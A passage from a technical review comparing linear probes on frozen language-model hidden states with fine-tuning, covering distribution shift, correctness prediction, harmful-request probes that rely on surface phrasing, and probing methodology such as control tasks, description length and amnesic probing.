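| 16 labels per class to 128 in total, development datasets | Closed-form classifier ahead of full fine-tuning and LoRA by 1.2 to 5.3 points, but about half a point behind prompt-based fine-tuning | Uddin and colleagues |
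| 512 to 8,192 labels, development datasets | Closed-form classifier ahead of full fine-tuning and LoRA by 0.3 to 0.6 points, and level with prompt-based fine-tuning | Uddin and colleagues |
| Star ratings and topics, 512 labels | Prompted linear probe about level with full fine-tuning and LoRA | Uddin and colleagues |
| 8,192 labels, held-out datasets | Prompt-based fine-tuning ahead of the closed-form classifier by 1.3 points | Uddin and colleagues |
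| Grammatical acceptability, 512 labels or more | Fine-tuning ahead of the closed-form classifier by 1.0 to 2.3 points | Uddin and colleagues |
| Medical records, 128 examples per class | Linear probe ahead of LoRA by 0.016 AUROC, within the margin of error | Hegselmann and colleagues |
| Made-up details in generated answers | LoRA ahead of the linear probe by 0.01 to 0.05 AUROC | *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* |
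| Preferences between two texts, 5,000 examples | Linear probe on paired prompts ahead of LoRA and full fine-tuning | Maiya and colleagues |

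## Results when test data differ from training data

A sentiment classifier trained on film reviews may later be used on restaurant reviews, and a filter trained on one collection of harmful requests will be applied to others. Either method could plausibly perform better under such a distribution shift. Fine-tuning adapts the backbone to the training texts, which may damage features that would have been useful on other data. But a probe has to rely on whatever separates the training classes in the frozen states, which may be something incidental, such as phrasing.

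Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) made the best-known argument for freezing in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. They proved their result for a very simple network and tested it on image classifiers.

### How fine-tuning can distort features

The simple network has two linear layers, f(x) = vᵀBx. The matrix B stands for the backbone, Bx for the hidden state and v for the head. If X holds one training input per row and Y holds the target values, the gradient of the squared error with respect to B is

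∂L/∂B = 2v(XBᵀv − Y)ᵀX

Each row of this gradient is a linear combination of training inputs. For a direction u orthogonal to all of them, Xu = 0, so the gradient has no effect on Bu. Fine-tuning therefore changes the hidden states only in directions that the training data cover. The head v changes to fit these new states, but it also has to work on the unchanged states in every other direction.

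An example with two input dimensions and a one-dimensional hidden state shows the effect. Suppose the true relation is y = 1.8x₁ + 1.8x₂, and pretraining has produced the state h = 0.9x₁ + 0.9x₂. These features are perfect because 2h always equals y. In the training data, however, x₂ is always zero.

A probe keeps h fixed and finds v = 2, which is correct everywhere. Fine-tuning, starting from v = 0, changes v and the weight b₁ on x₁ but not the weight b₂ on x₂, which gets no gradient. With very small steps, b₁² − v² stays constant at 0.81. Training stops when v × b₁ = 1.8, at b₁ = 1.5 and v = 1.2.

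| | b₁ | b₂ | v | Prediction for (1, 0) | Prediction for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | – | – | – | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Probe | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Fine-tuning from v = 0 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.08 |

Both methods fit the training data perfectly, but the fine-tuned model's prediction is 40% too low in the new direction. Stopping earlier wouldn't help, since v rises from 0 to 1.2 and never gets near 2. Starting from a better head would help, and v = 1 gives a prediction of 1.24 for (0, 1).

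The probe does well here only because the pretrained features are right. If the true coefficient of x₂ were 1.08, the fine-tuned model would be correct by luck and the probe would be wrong. Fine-tuning also does better when the features are imperfect and the training data cover both directions. If the true relation were y = 1.8x₁ + 0.9x₂ and the data were spread equally over both directions, the best probe would predict 1.35 for both (1, 0) and (0, 1), while fine-tuning could fit both exactly.

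Kumar and colleagues proved general versions of both results. When the training inputs cover only some directions of the input space, the probe's error on shifted data becomes negligible compared with fine-tuning's as the pretrained features approach the ideal ones. When the features are imperfect, fine-tuning has lower error on data like the training data.

### Ten shifts in image classification

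To see whether this happens in deep networks, Kumar and colleagues trained image classifiers on six datasets and tested them on ten shifted ones. In one case, the category "bear" consisted of black bears and sloth bears in training, and of brown bears and polar bears in the shifted test. In DomainNet, the training images were sketches and the shifted test images were photographs, clip art and paintings. CIFAR-10.1 is a much milder shift, because its creators collected its photographs in nearly the same way as the original CIFAR-10. These are accuracies in percent:

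| Method | Unshifted data, mean of 6 | Shifted data, mean of 10 | DomainNet, shifted | CIFAR-10.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 | 55.5 | 92.3 |
| Linear probe | 82.9 | 66.2 | 79.7 | 82.7 |
| Probe, then fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 | 80.7 | 93.5 |

Fine-tuning scored 2.2 points higher than the probe on unshifted data but 6.9 points lower on shifted data. The probe scored higher on eight of the ten shifted datasets. The exceptions were CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, both designed to replicate the original test data closely.

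The probe's average lead was larger than its lead under a typical shift because most of it came from three of the ten datasets. The probe led by 24 points on DomainNet and by 18 on each of two variants of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Its lead on the other seven datasets averaged 1.2 points. On DomainNet, the probe also led by 4.9 points on sketches, the type of image used for training, so fine-tuning was already doing poorly before the shift.

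The experiments partly support the proposed mechanism. Even when Kumar and colleagues chose the learning rate and stopping point by accuracy on the shifted test data, fine-tuning averaged 61.3% and the probe 67.1%. This fits the prediction that early stopping can't solve the problem. On the animal dataset, fine-tuning moved the hidden states by an average distance of 0.0188 for unshifted images and 0.0167 for shifted ones. The states for shifted images moved less, as predicted, but only slightly, whereas in the linear model a state in a completely new direction wouldn't move at all.

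All inputs to a deep network pass through the same weights, so an update computed on one input also changes the hidden states of others. Ren and colleagues give a formula for how fine-tuning changes hidden states, in which Kⱼₙ measures this influence. The linear model is the extreme case, where the influence is zero for new inputs. A language model uses the same layers for every text, so its hidden states for different texts may also largely move together.

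The quality of pretraining matters too. With features from an older pretraining method, fine-tuning could beat the probe even on shifted data.

### Fitting the probe before fine-tuning

The theory gives another reason to fit the head first, as a probe, and then fine-tune. In the two-dimensional example, fine-tuning from v = 2 changes nothing, because the error is already zero. Real features are imperfect, so the backbone still changes, but much less than in ordinary fine-tuning. On the animal images, the states moved about a twentieth as far.

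Fitting the probe first and then fine-tuning gave the best average accuracy on both unshifted and shifted images. It beat ordinary fine-tuning on all ten shifted datasets, with little extra computation. It did clearly worse only on unshifted satellite images, where it scored 51.8% and ordinary fine-tuning scored 56.5%. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the pretrained features were poor for those images, in which case keeping them would be a disadvantage.

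Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, applied the same procedure to RoBERTa-base, a small encoder. They used 13 text-classification datasets, including several sentiment datasets from different sources. They report that fitting the probe before fine-tuning worked better than ordinary fine-tuning, both on texts from the training distribution and on shifted texts.

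Their analysis adds a second reason why the hidden states move less. Besides making smaller errors, a fitted head has much larger weights than a random one. In the formula from Ren and colleagues for the change in hidden states, the head's weights W appear once. The corresponding change in a text's class scores s(x) is approximately

Δs(x) ≈ η Σᵢ [(h(x)·h(xᵢ) + 1)I + W K(x, xᵢ) Wᵀ] δᵢ

where η is the learning rate, δᵢ is the error e_yᵢ − pᵢ on training text i, I is the identity matrix and K(x, xᵢ) is the same influence as Kⱼₙ. The first part of the change in scores comes from updating the head, and the second from moving the hidden states. W appears twice in that second part. With weights ten times as large and the same errors, the states move ten times as far, but this movement changes the scores by a hundred times as much. The model can therefore reach a given change in scores with a tenth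 of the movement.

On RTE, a small test of whether one sentence implies another, fitting a probe raised the overall size of the head's weights from 0.78 to 31.0, while ordinary fine-tuning left it at 0.78. With LoRA, the hidden states moved a distance of 4.6 when the probe was fitted first, compared with 10.6 when it was not.

Large weights also tend to produce overconfident probabilities. On RTE, expected calibration error was 11.9% with LoRA alone and 18.1% with a probe fitted before LoRA. Tomihari and Sato reduced this error with temperature scaling, which divides all class scores by a constant chosen on validation data, changing the probabilities but not the predicted classes. Calibration error fell to between 5.1% and 6.2% for LoRA and full fine-tuning, with or without fitting a probe first.

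These results show that the procedure can work on text, but they come from one small encoder. The equations also describe small changes to the model rather than a full training run. It is also unclear how strong the probe's penalty should be, because a weak penalty keeps the backbone closer to its original state, which helps when the frozen features are good but limits how much fine-tuning can improve poor ones.

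### Sentiment classifiers on other reviews

If freezing generally protected against distribution shift, it should help when a sentiment classifier moves from one kind of review to another. Uddin and colleagues tested this with RoBERTa-large, using an earlier version of their closed-form classifier with fewer templates. They first trained on SST-2, which consists of sentences from film reviews, and tested on full-length IMDB film reviews and Yelp reviews. They then repeated the experiment with six different training datasets, testing each classifier on reviews from other sources. These are mean accuracies in percent:

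| Training data | Closed-form | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | Prompt-based fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, 512 labels | 91.44 | 90.57 | 89.33 | 86.82 |
| SST-2, 2,048 labels | 93.03 | 93.17 | 92.65 | 89.65 |
| SST-2, 8,192 labels | 92.45 | 93.14 | 92.87 | 89.42 |
| Each of six datasets, 512 labels | 90.17 | 91.10 | 90.95 | 90.07 |

With 512 labels from SST-2, the frozen method outperformed all three kinds of fine-tuning. Over six training datasets, however, it was 0.9 points behind full fine-tuning and 0.8 behind LoRA. The large deficit of prompt-based fine-tuning also disappeared, because it came from SST-2 and one other dataset, both made up of sentences from the same film-review website. Uddin and colleagues therefore don't claim that a frozen encoder makes a classifier more robust.

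The method for choosing among frozen classifiers made a much larger difference. The first version used only the validation texts, while a later version also used cross-validated predictions on the training texts. With 8,192 labels from SST-2, this change raised accuracy on IMDB and Yelp from 82.1% to 92.5%. On the development datasets, where training and test texts came from the same source, it raised average accuracy by only 0.02 points. Two classifiers on the same frozen encoder can have similar accuracy on texts from the training source but differ by about ten points on texts from other sources. This is a single example that stood out in the shifted test results, so the effect may usually be smaller.

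These results don't extend directly to ordinary linear probes, because the experiment on other reviews didn't include one.

### Predicting whether an answer is correct

Fine-tuning had a clearer advantage in Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*. The task was to estimate the probability that a language model's answer to a question was correct. The study used 7- and 13-billion-weight versions of Llama-2 and the 7-billion-weight Mistral, each with and without chat training, and compared three classifiers:

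- *Probe.* A small neural network reads the frozen last-layer state after the question and the proposed answer.
- *LoRA.* The same network sits on top of a backbone that LoRA also trains.
- *LoRA with a prompt.* The text also asks whether the answer is correct, and LoRA trains the model to respond with a token for "no" or "yes".

Kapoor and colleagues trained on about 20,000 labelled answers from 16 datasets and tested on MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects. They used MMLU both in its original multiple-choice form and in an open-ended form, where the model wrote the answer without seeing the options. GPT-3.5 Turbo graded the open-ended answers.

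On multiple-choice questions, the frozen probe had a lower expected calibration error and a higher AUROC than methods that require no training, such as prompting the model to state its confidence. The probe was no longer good enough on open-ended questions, where LoRA with a prompt beat it on both measures by a wider margin than on multiple-choice questions.

Kapoor and colleagues also trained classifiers on either multiple-choice or open-ended questions and tested them on the other format. Transfer from multiple-choice to open-ended questions was harder. The probe transferred poorly, while LoRA with a prompt, trained on multiple-choice questions, did better on open-ended questions than a probe trained on open-ended questions. This is the opposite of what one would expect from the feature-distortion argument, since the classifier with the modified backbone transferred better.

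LoRA worked well, however, only when Kapoor and colleagues added a term to the loss that penalises the fine-tuned model for predicting different text from the original model. This term greatly improved the classifier's probabilities, reducing the average calibration error from 29.9% to 10.8%, but made little difference to how well it ranked answers, with AUROC rising from 0.702 to 0.716.

Another test, which didn't include a frozen probe, used 62 easy programming problems, a kind of task missing from the training data. LoRA with a prompt had a higher AUROC than the model's own untrained judgement on all three models tested. On Mistral 7B, it scored 0.851, compared with 0.662. On the other two models, its calibration was slightly worse than the untrained judgement's. One of these was Llama-2 7B, where the AUROC of 0.800 is almost meaningless because the model solved only two of the 62 problems.

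The study doesn't fairly test the best that frozen states can do, because the probe used only the last layer and its prompt didn't include a question about whether the answer was correct. LoRA with a prompt therefore differed from the probe in both training and wording. Templates helped the probes of Cho and colleagues, so a prompted probe might have closed part of this gap too. The probe was also non-linear, so its failure doesn't directly show how a linear probe would have performed.

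Two other experiments suggest that the probe may have worked mainly by recognising difficult kinds of questions. In the first, Kapoor and colleagues replaced the answers in the training data with wrong ones but kept the original labels, so a classifier could learn only which questions the model tends to get wrong, not how to check an answer. LoRA with a prompt, trained on these data, did about as well as the frozen probe trained on the real answers. In the second, classifiers on general-purpose text vectors from unrelated models also matched the probe. LoRA with a prompt did much better when trained on the real answers, so it must have learned something about how answers relate to questions.

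### Correctness probes across question formats

*From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on whether linear probes have the same weakness. It compared 19 kinds of information from inside a language model as inputs for predicting whether an answer was correct. The default classifier was linear, and the seven datasets covered short-answer, yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions.

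When the training and test questions came from the same dataset, raw hidden states were among the best inputs. A linear probe on the final token's last-layer state had an average AUROC of 0.819 across five models. A few hundred labelled answers gave most of the benefit.

The next table shows results for one of the models, Qwen-3-8B, when the test questions came from a different dataset, in either the same format or another one. The lookback ratio is the share of attention that each attention head gives to the question rather than to the answer so far. Internal variance consists of three numbers. Two measure how much the hidden states differ between layers, and the third is the model's average uncertainty about the next token.

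| Input to the linear probe | AUROC, new dataset in the same format | AUROC, new format |
|---|---|---|
| Last-token state | 0.792 | 0.603 |
| Mean state over tokens and layers | 0.797 | 0.640 |
| Lookback ratio | 0.821 | 0.547 |
| Internal variance | 0.760 | 0.746 |

Hidden-state probes worked well on new questions of the same type, but much less well when the format changed. This agrees with the results of Kapoor and colleagues and shows that their probe's non-linearity was not the only problem. The non-linearity may still have made transfer worse, as it generally did when Srey and colleagues replaced the linear classifier with a small neural network.

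The probe on internal variance lost very little performance when the format changed, which suggests that a probe with only three inputs is less likely to fit peculiarities of one dataset. But this input isn't reliably robust either. Some measures of variation between layers were associated with correct answers in one dataset and with wrong answers in another. The ranking of the inputs also changed considerably on a different model, Gemma-3-12B.

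Srey and colleagues also tested probes on individual factual claims in longer texts. They trained a linear probe for Qwen-3-8B on 256 claims from biographies. Its AUROC was 0.782 on other claims from the same set, but averaged only 0.620 on eight other sets of texts, about topics such as cities, books and films. The model's uncertainty about the next token, used without any training, did worse than the probe on the original set (0.669) but better on the others (0.682).

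With 128 training claims, replacing the linear probe with a small neural network raised AUROC from 0.724 to 0.737 on the original biographies but lowered it from 0.608 to 0.572 on claims about other topics. The labels may account for part of the decline on new topics, because the model that assigned them had reference texts for the biographies but not for the other claims.

The comparison confirms that probes on raw hidden states can transfer poorly to new formats. It didn't include fine-tuned classifiers, so a classifier fine-tuned with LoRA might have lost just as much performance on the same data.

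### Surface cues in harmful requests

Probes for detecting harmful requests are the most extreme example of probes that work only on familiar data. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained linear-style probes on the last-layer state of the final token in seven open models with 4 to 72 billion weights. The probes were support vector machines, which separate two classes by the widest possible margin.

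The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on held-out prompts from the same collections, but they caught only between 0% and 43% of the requests in two new collections of harmful requests. For example, a probe on Llama-3.1-70B was 99.4% accurate on held-out prompts but caught only 0.5% of the requests in one new collection and 0.4% in the other. Probes on larger models were not consistently better.

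Each new test set contained only one class. The low scores therefore show that the probes labelled almost every new request as harmless, but not whether they still ranked harmful requests above harmless ones. If they did, a different threshold might recover much of the performance. AUROC on a mixture of new harmful and harmless requests would have measured this ranking.

Prompt format probably contributed. As the name ForbiddenQuestions suggests, the harmful training prompts were largely questions, while the harmless ones from Alpaca were mostly instructions. The new harmful requests were also mostly instructions. A classifier that had learned to tell questions from instructions would do very well in training and then label harmful instructions as harmless.

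Three further experiments suggest that the probes relied on wording. First, a naive Bayes classifier, which uses only counts of words and short phrases, was 84% to 100% accurate on test data similar to the training data, and usually above 95%. A probe could therefore do well on the original test without identifying harmfulness.

Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of requests but keep their structure, changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread", for example. Probes trained on the original requests and ordinary harmless prompts correctly labelled only 8% to 37% of the edited requests as harmless. After GPT-4o also rephrased the edited requests, the probes labelled 83% to 100% correctly. For one collection on Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy rose from 21% to 96%. Rephrasing kept the harmless meaning, so the original phrasing must have caused most of the errors.

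Third, the probes wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process".

Wang and colleagues conclude that probes learn superficial patterns instead of harmfulness. Their results show this for probes trained on these collections, but not for probes in general. In the training data, phrasing distinguished the two classes almost as well as meaning did, so probes could fit the data by relying on phrasing. A fine-tuned classifier could do the same, perhaps to a greater extent, because fine-tuning can also change the hidden states to make differences in phrasing easier to detect. The experiments described here did not include a fine-tuned model for comparison.

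Training on harmless requests in the same form as harmful ones, and on harmless sentences with alarming words, could reduce the problem.

### Which shifts favour which method

The case for freezing is strongest when the test inputs look very different from the training inputs but the pretrained features still separate the classes in the same way. The clearest example is a change from sketches to photographs. The evidence for a large advantage comes mainly from images. On sentiment in reviews from other sources, fine-tuned classifiers scored about one point higher on average than frozen ones. There is little reason to expect a probe to gain an advantage when the new data closely resemble the training data.

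When the form of the task changes between training and testing, fine-tuning with a prompt does better than probing, at least for judging whether answers are correct. The prompt may be much of the reason, since the model is given the same question whatever the format of the text. It will be unclear how much of the advantage comes from changing the backbone until someone tests a prompted probe under the same shift. A change from short to very long inputs is a separate problem that matters mainly for monitoring deployed models.

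When an incidental cue separates the training classes, both linear probes and fine-tuned classifiers can fail on test data where that cue no longer predicts the label. More labeled texts from the same source won't help if they contain the same cue. Adding training texts in which the cue doesn't match the correct label is more useful.

A developer who has the resources for fine-tuning and expects a shift can reasonably include fitting a probe first and then fine-tuning in the comparison. This also produces the frozen classifier, so the developer can test both on the same few hundred labelled texts from the new source. The test should measure AUROC as well as the error rates at the chosen threshold. If AUROC is still high but the error rates have risen, a new threshold may be enough. If AUROC has fallen too, the classifier needs different features or training data.

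## What the gap shows about what the frozen model encodes

When a linear probe does as well as fine-tuning, it is tempting to conclude that the pretrained model already knew the difference between the classes. That conclusion combines four separate claims:

- *The label is linearly decodable.* A linear classifier can predict it from the hidden states of texts outside its training set.
- *The information is present.* Some classifier, however complex, could recover the label from those states.
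- *The model uses the information.* Without it, the model's own output would be different.
- *The model represents the concept.* Its hidden states track harmfulness, for example, and not just a kind of phrasing that is common in harmful requests.

A probe's held-out accuracy directly shows only that the label is linearly decodable on data like the test set. The hidden states must then contain information about the label, but the model may not use it. A probe can rely on directions in the hidden state that have little effect on what the model writes, as in Buckmann and Hill's decomposition of a probe's score. High accuracy also doesn't show that the model represents the concept. For example, Wang and colleagues' probes for harmful requests were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but missed most harmful requests in new collections.

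A poor probe doesn't refute the other claims either. A model can use information that no linear classifier picks up.

### Any labels fit when dimensions outnumber texts

Take 512 labelled texts and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, the size in Mistral 7B. Write the labels as yᵢ = 1 or −1. A probe fits all of them exactly if

w·hᵢ + b = yᵢ, for i = 1 to 512

Matching a linear probe's outputs to the labels of 512 texts means solving 512 linear equations with 4,097 unknowns, which are the probe's 4,096 weights and its bias. The equations have a solution for every choice of labels if no hidden state is a weighted sum of the others with weights adding up to 1. Real hidden states of different texts will nearly always meet this condition. The probe can therefore reproduce any of the 2⁵¹² possible labellings, including one chosen by coin flips.

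In two dimensions, a straight line can separate three points that aren't in a row under all eight labellings. For the four corners of a square, it can separate 14 of the 16 labellings, and fails only when one pair of opposite corners has one label and the other pair has the other. A flat boundary can handle more points as the number of dimensions rises. In 4,096 dimensions, it can separate half of all labellings of 8,194 points in general position, so a perfect fit isn't informative even with thousands of training texts.

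If the labels are assigned by coin flip, a probe will be right about half the time on new texts, however well it fits the training set. Held-out accuracy well above that level shows that the hidden states and the labels share some regularity, but not what that regularity is.

### Control tasks

In tasks that label individual words, a probe can score well on held-out data by memorising each word's label, since the same words occur in the training and test sentences. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their main example was tagging each word in news text with one of 45 parts of speech, using hidden states from ELMo. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and applied it to every occurrence of that word. The tags have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can predict them only by recognising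 each word and memorising its tag.

Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. These are results in percent for ELMo's first layer:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large network was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on real part-of-speech tags, but 21.6 points more accurate on random tags, which a probe can learn only by memorising them. The large network's high accuracy on real tags is therefore weaker evidence than the linear probe's that ELMo encodes parts of speech, although the linear probe also memorised many of the random tags.

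Layers can also rank differently by selectivity than by accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to pick up from the first layer, which may explain its lead in accuracy.

That explanation also exposes a weakness of the method, because accuracy on random tags depends on the hidden states as well as on the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that prompts the language model itself to do the tagging. The probe reached 74.5% accuracy on random tags, which would suggest that it was unselective, but other tests in the same study suggested otherwise. The paper therefore questions the assumption that a representation contains nothing useful for a random task.

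Classifying whole texts requires a different control. Each text normally occurs only once, so a probe trained on shuffled labels will be near chance on new texts, whatever its capacity. A more useful control gives random labels to something that recurs in both sets, such as the author, the source or the prompt template. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning succeeds when patched into the model. States from earlier positions succeed more often, so one control gives every state at the same position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. The real probes had learned more than position, since their AUROC exceeded the shuffled control's by an average of 0.284 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.263 on a 7-billion-parameter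 Qwen model.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation "genuinely encodes the target property". This goes too far because, for example, a control for position can't rule out a shortcut based on length or phrasing.

### How many bits the labels take

Accuracy also doesn't show how much data the probe needed or how complex it had to be. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this as the length of a message. Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the hidden states, but only the sender has the labels. The better a probe predicts the labels, the fewer bits the sender needs to transmit them, since a label with predicted probability p takes −log₂ p bits. But the receiver doesn't have the trained probe, so the message length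 must also account for the probe in some way.

The simpler of their two methods, the online code, sends the labels in blocks. The first t₁ labels cost log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of classes. The sender and receiver then both fit the same probe to the labels sent so far and use it to encode the next block. With blocks ending at t₁, t₂ and so on up to t_S, the total is

L = t₁ log₂ K − Σₛ log₂ pₛ(labels tₛ + 1 to tₛ₊₁ | their hidden states)

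where pₛ is the probe fitted to the first tₛ labels and the sum runs from s = 1 to S − 1. A label that is easy to learn from a few examples gets a short code.

For example, suppose 80 texts in two classes are split into blocks ending at 10, 20, 40 and 80, and the first block takes 1 bit per label. With one set of hidden states, the probe needs 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 bits per label in the last three blocks, for a total of 10 + 5 + 6 + 8 = 29 bits. With another set, it needs 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, for a total of 10 + 9 + 16 + 8 = 43 bits. The final probes are equally good, but the label is much easier to learn from the first set.

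On the part-of-speech task, online code length separated real tags from random ones better than accuracy did. With ELMo's initial word vectors and a large probe, accuracy was higher on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the code was 302 kilobits for random tags and 173 for real ones. Code length also showed a clearer difference between a trained and an untrained network. In a second tagging experiment, randomising all of ELMo's weights above the word vectors lowered accuracy only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but lengthened the code by about half, from 192 to 294 kilobits.

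The number of labels also matters when comparing probes with fine-tuning. On Uddin and colleagues' development datasets, the plain and prompted probes were 9.2 points apart with 64 labels but only 1.2 points apart with 8,192. Comparing them only at the larger size would hide most of the prompt's benefit. Description length accounts for the whole learning curve, but it can't show whether the model uses the information. A misleading cue can also have a very short description length if it's easy to learn.

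### Hidden states can't contain more than the text

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, raised a more basic objection to using probes to find out what a model encodes. Let X be a text, Y its label and h(X) the hidden states, which the frozen model computes from the text alone. Mutual information, written I, measures how many bits one variable reveals about another to an ideal observer. Processing can't increase it, so

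I(Y; h(X)) ≤ I(Y; X)

If different texts always produce different hidden states, an ideal observer could recover the text from the states. In this sense, the states of any such network contain exactly as much information about the label as the text does, whether the network is pretrained, fine-tuned or random. Claiming that the information is present is then almost trivial, since the amount depends only on how much the text reveals about the label.

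Pimentel and colleagues therefore reject the idea that a probe should be simple. If the aim is to estimate mutual information, the best probe is the one that predicts most accurately, because any weaker probe underestimates that information. They also see no reason to penalise memorisation, as selectivity does, since learning a language involves memorising words.

Their own experiments show why the ideal observer isn't enough. They trained large probes to predict parts of speech in 11 languages, using either a multilingual version of BERT or fastText, a set of fixed word vectors that ignore context. In English, the average uncertainty about a word's tag was 3.61 bits without either representation, 0.23 bits with BERT and 0.39 with fastText. In Turkish, however, BERT left 0.36 bits and fastText 0.23. BERT's states can't contain less information than the word alone, because in theory an observer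 could identify the word from them. The probe couldn't learn to extract all of that information from 37,769 training words.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information in a way that takes this difficulty into account. They choose a set V of classifiers that the observer may use, and define the remaining uncertainty as the lowest average loss that any of them can reach:

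H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of the average of −log f(y | x)

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

H_V(Y) is the lowest loss that classifiers in V can achieve without access to X. Strictly, H_V(Y) and H_V(Y | X) are lower limits that a classifier may approach without reaching. If V contains every possible classifier, I_V is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear classifiers with a softmax, I_V measures how linearly decodable the label is.

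Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase through computation. Xu and colleagues compare this to decrypting a message. The encrypted text already determines the plain text, but a reader who can't break the code learns nothing from it.

Suppose two features a and b are each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a label is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. A linear classifier on a and b can do no better than predict a probability of 0.5 for every input, so it gains zero bits about the label. The label equals a + b − 2ab, so if a layer also computes the product ab, a linear classifier can gain the full bit, although the layer has added no information about the input.

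Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that researchers who use simple probes may be interested in ease of extraction, and recommend that future work define it more carefully. It makes sense to interpret a comparison with fine-tuning in terms of ease of extraction too. A probe that matches fine-tuning shows that pretraining made the label easy to extract, while one that falls short shows that pretraining did not make it easy enough for that classifier and that number of labeled examples. Neither result depends on whether an ideal observer could recover the information.

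### Removing the information to test whether the model uses it

To test whether a model uses a property, researchers can remove it from the hidden states and see whether the model's output changes. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT's last layer. They fitted a linear classifier to predict the property and removed the directions it used. They repeated this on what remained until a new classifier did at most one point better than always choosing the most common class.

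For a classifier with a single row of weights w, each removal is

h′ = h − (w·h / ‖w‖²) w

For example, if h = (2, 1) and w = (0.6, 0.8), then w·h = 2 and ‖w‖² = 1, so h′ = (0.8, −0.6). The new score w·h′ is zero, as it would be for every other text, so the classifier gives all texts the same score.

Removing directions can do damage whatever they encode, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. BERT's states have 768 dimensions. The last two columns show how often BERT still predicted the correct word, compared with about 94% before any removal:

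| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Most common class (%) | Directions removed | After random removal (%) | After removing the property (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-grained part of speech | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
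| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

The probes detected the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, but removing this information didn't harm word prediction. Removing information about coarse parts of speech made word prediction much worse, far more than random removal did. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removal harmed word prediction (0.085), although six properties are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

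The result also depends on the model's task. In the experiment above, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When it had to fill in a hidden word, its accuracy was 57.7%. Removing information about where phrases start lowered this to 56.9%, and doing the same for where they end lowered it to 56.2%. Random removal lowered it only to 57.5% and 57.3%. BERT seems to make slight use of phrase boundaries when it has to guess a word from context.

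The result of a removal test can be ambiguous whether or not performance falls. If it falls, the removed directions may also have contained something correlated with the property. Elazar and colleagues checked this by giving the model back the correct value of the property and retraining its output layer. That restored performance for most properties, but not for grammatical relations between words, for which they had removed 738 of the 768 directions. If performance doesn't fall, the model may have used the property in an earlier layer, or may still have it in a form that linear classifiers can't detect.

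For a prompted text classifier, a similar test would remove the probe's directions from the hidden states and check whether the model's answer changes more than it does when random directions are removed. This would show whether the model uses the probe's directions to answer. The probe can classify well even if the model doesn't use them, because the classification comes from the probe's output.

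Masrour, Thai and Emi (2026), in *Seeing in Pangram Space*, give an example from a fine-tuned model. Their company, Pangram, trains a language model to tell human writing from AI writing. A linear probe on its hidden states identified which of six model families had written an AI text with up to 91% accuracy, although the detector's training labels didn't include the family. An earlier version of the detector was better at detecting AI text than its predecessor, even though it encoded the family less clearly in its later layers. A detector can therefore improve while this information becomes harder to decode. The researchers compared whole versions and didn't remove the information from any of them, so each version may still make some use of it.

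### Separating a concept from its correlates

A probe for grammatical categories may instead detect particular words, since many words nearly always belong to the same category. A probe for harmful requests may detect questions, and Kapoor and colleagues' probe for correct answers may have detected difficult kinds of questions.

Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, address this by reversing the direction of the probe. Their encoding probe is a linear regression that predicts the hidden state from a list of known features of the text. It measures the share of the variation in the states that those features can't explain:

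unexplained variance = squared prediction errors / total squared variation = 1 − R²

The researchers then leave out one group of features and fit the regression again. Suppose word identity and grammar together leave 40% of the variance unexplained. If leaving out grammar raises the unexplained share only to 40.1%, grammar adds almost nothing to what word identity already explains. If the share rises to 45%, the states vary with grammar in ways that word identity doesn't account for.

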